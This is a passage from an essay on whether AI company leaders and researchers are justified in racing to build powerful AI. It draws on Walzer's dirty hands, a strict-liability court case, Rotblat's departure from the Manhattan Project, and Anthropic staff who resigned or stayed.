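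There is at least as much evidence on the other side. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Any time Anthropic has taken away by speeding up its rivals should therefore count heavily against it. He also acknowledged that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

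Amodei also concedes, in a footnote to the November essay, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Responding to this, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. If a company in second place could have most of the good influence and cause less of the acceleration, a leader who wanted only to lower the risk would have a reason to slow down.

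Nobody can put a reliable number on either effect, so much depends on who makes the judgment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader in that position may be sincere and still overrate the company's good influence. People below the top face pressure too. Mrinank Sharma, a researcher who had left Anthropic earlier, wrote that the organisation "constantly" faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", as quoted by Gizmodo. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value, but admits that some risk of distortion remains.

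A leader could reduce this problem by asking people with no stake in the company to estimate its effect on the whole industry, and publishing their estimate. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let in assess the company itself rather than its effect on the industry, so they could find that it is careful without finding that it makes the race safer.

### Dirty hands

Even if the defence succeeds and the company really does lower the total risk, its leader may still be to blame. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer doubted that a justification always removes blame. In his 1973 essay on dirty hands, a politician who has promised to end a colonial war must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day. The politician believes that torture is always wrong.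 Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order, and that he is guilty of a moral crime if he does.

This is familiar, although it sounds like a contradiction. We would think less of the politician if he slept well that night, and the prisoner would still have been wronged if he turned out to know nothing. Walzer did not think feeling guilty was enough. He was drawn to Albert Camus's play about Russian revolutionaries who kill a grand duke and accept execution as their punishment, and he regretted that we have no comparable way to punish politicians.

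AI leaders fit the example imperfectly. Voters chose Walzer's politician to act for them, but nobody elected the heads of AI companies. The politician was also dealing with bombs that other people had planted, while AI companies make dangerous systems themselves. And Walzer wanted the person with dirty hands to suffer for it, but a leader whose company succeeds will probably become very rich.

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that they were right to cause. In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, because a violent storm made it unsafe to leave, and the ship battered the dock. In 1910 the state's highest court found that the crew had acted prudently, but it still held that the shipowner, who had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense, had to pay for the damage.

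Under the same principle, AI companies would owe more than Amodei has proposed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei proposes holding a company liable when its lack of reasonable care leads to harm. A company that took reasonable care and still caused an accident would then owe its victims nothing. Leaders who say they endanger the public for its own good should accept a stricter rule and pay for the damage even when nobody at the company was careless. Someone who thinks a full justification removes all blame can agree, because owing compensation is different from deserving blame. Compensation would matter a great deal after a smaller disaster, though it would be useless after an extinction.

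### Rotblat and the end of a justification

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the wartime Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. He asked to go home, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

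Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined out of the same fear of a German bomb, but almost all of them stayed. He recalled in 1985 that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Saving lives may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a different reason from the fear of a German bomb, which no longer justified the work. Rotblat also came to doubt his original reasoning, because he thought the threat of retaliation would not have stopped Hitler from using a bomb in his last days.

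An AI leader who takes part only because others would build the technology anyway has to stop if that ceases to be true. Rotblat could rely on a single piece of news from Germany. The premise behind the AI race will probably weaken more gradually, as one rival after another accepts limits, and a leader who waits for unmistakable news may never receive it. Asked by a reader when it would be a good idea for Anthropic to drop out, Carlsmith writes that such a time may come and that the company might then turn to advocacy or to publishing safety research, but he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out despite the commercial momentum. A leader who relies on the better-with-me argument should say in advance what would make it no longer hold, for example by naming the rivals whose verified halt would be enough.

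A leader should also notice when the premise changes. If the American companies agreed to stop, Amodei could still say, as he did in November, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He may be right, but he would need separate evidence of how close those states are. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, the fear of authoritarian rivals may justify staying in the race but not its present speed.

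### Leaving or staying to object

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, while the race was still at full speed. He had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. By leaving two months early, he gave up his Anthropic shares, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had a stake in OpenAI. His posts announcing the decision reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

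Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure, not fake. He accepted that his colleagues understood the stakes and believed that nobody else would act responsibly. But in a passage quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he called the race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be launching from Slack, its office chat service. He wrote that trying to make superintelligence safe at top speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

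Coxon's standard is stricter than the break-even test. A company could make the race somewhat safer and still fail his standard, because an agreement to slow down might make everyone much safer. Coxon thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements between American companies more feasible. His standard is reasonable for a leader who could help bring about an agreement. It is too strict if it means that nobody may work on safety at a frontier company until every alternative has failed, since the work may be needed in the meantime.

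Two of his colleagues agreed with much of what he said and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger and Marks are in some ways more like George than Anthropic's founders were, because they hold particular posts that less worried people might otherwise fill.

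The chance to object from within is a good reason to stay only for someone who does object. In a TIME interview that The Bhutanese republished as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said many colleagues were almost resigned to the race, so they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. That work may well help, but people who never call for the company to change cannot also claim to be changing it from within.

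Leaving has limits too. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger. Coxon did propose that the leading companies at least agree not to speed up the use of AI to build its own successors, but after resigning he could no longer press for this inside one of them. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon's posts. The posts may have influenced him, but the July attack and the employees' letter had already brought the subject to every leader's attention, so the timing is weak evidence that they did.

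A chief executive may do more good by staying than by resigning if the board would appoint someone more reckless, just as George may do more good by taking the job. But this is a reason to stay and slow the company down, unless slowing down would get the executive dismissed. Amodei seems to have been fairly safe from dismissal. One reader of Carlsmith's post understood that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the company's five board seats, so investors could not remove him on their own unless a large majority of them first voted to change the trust.
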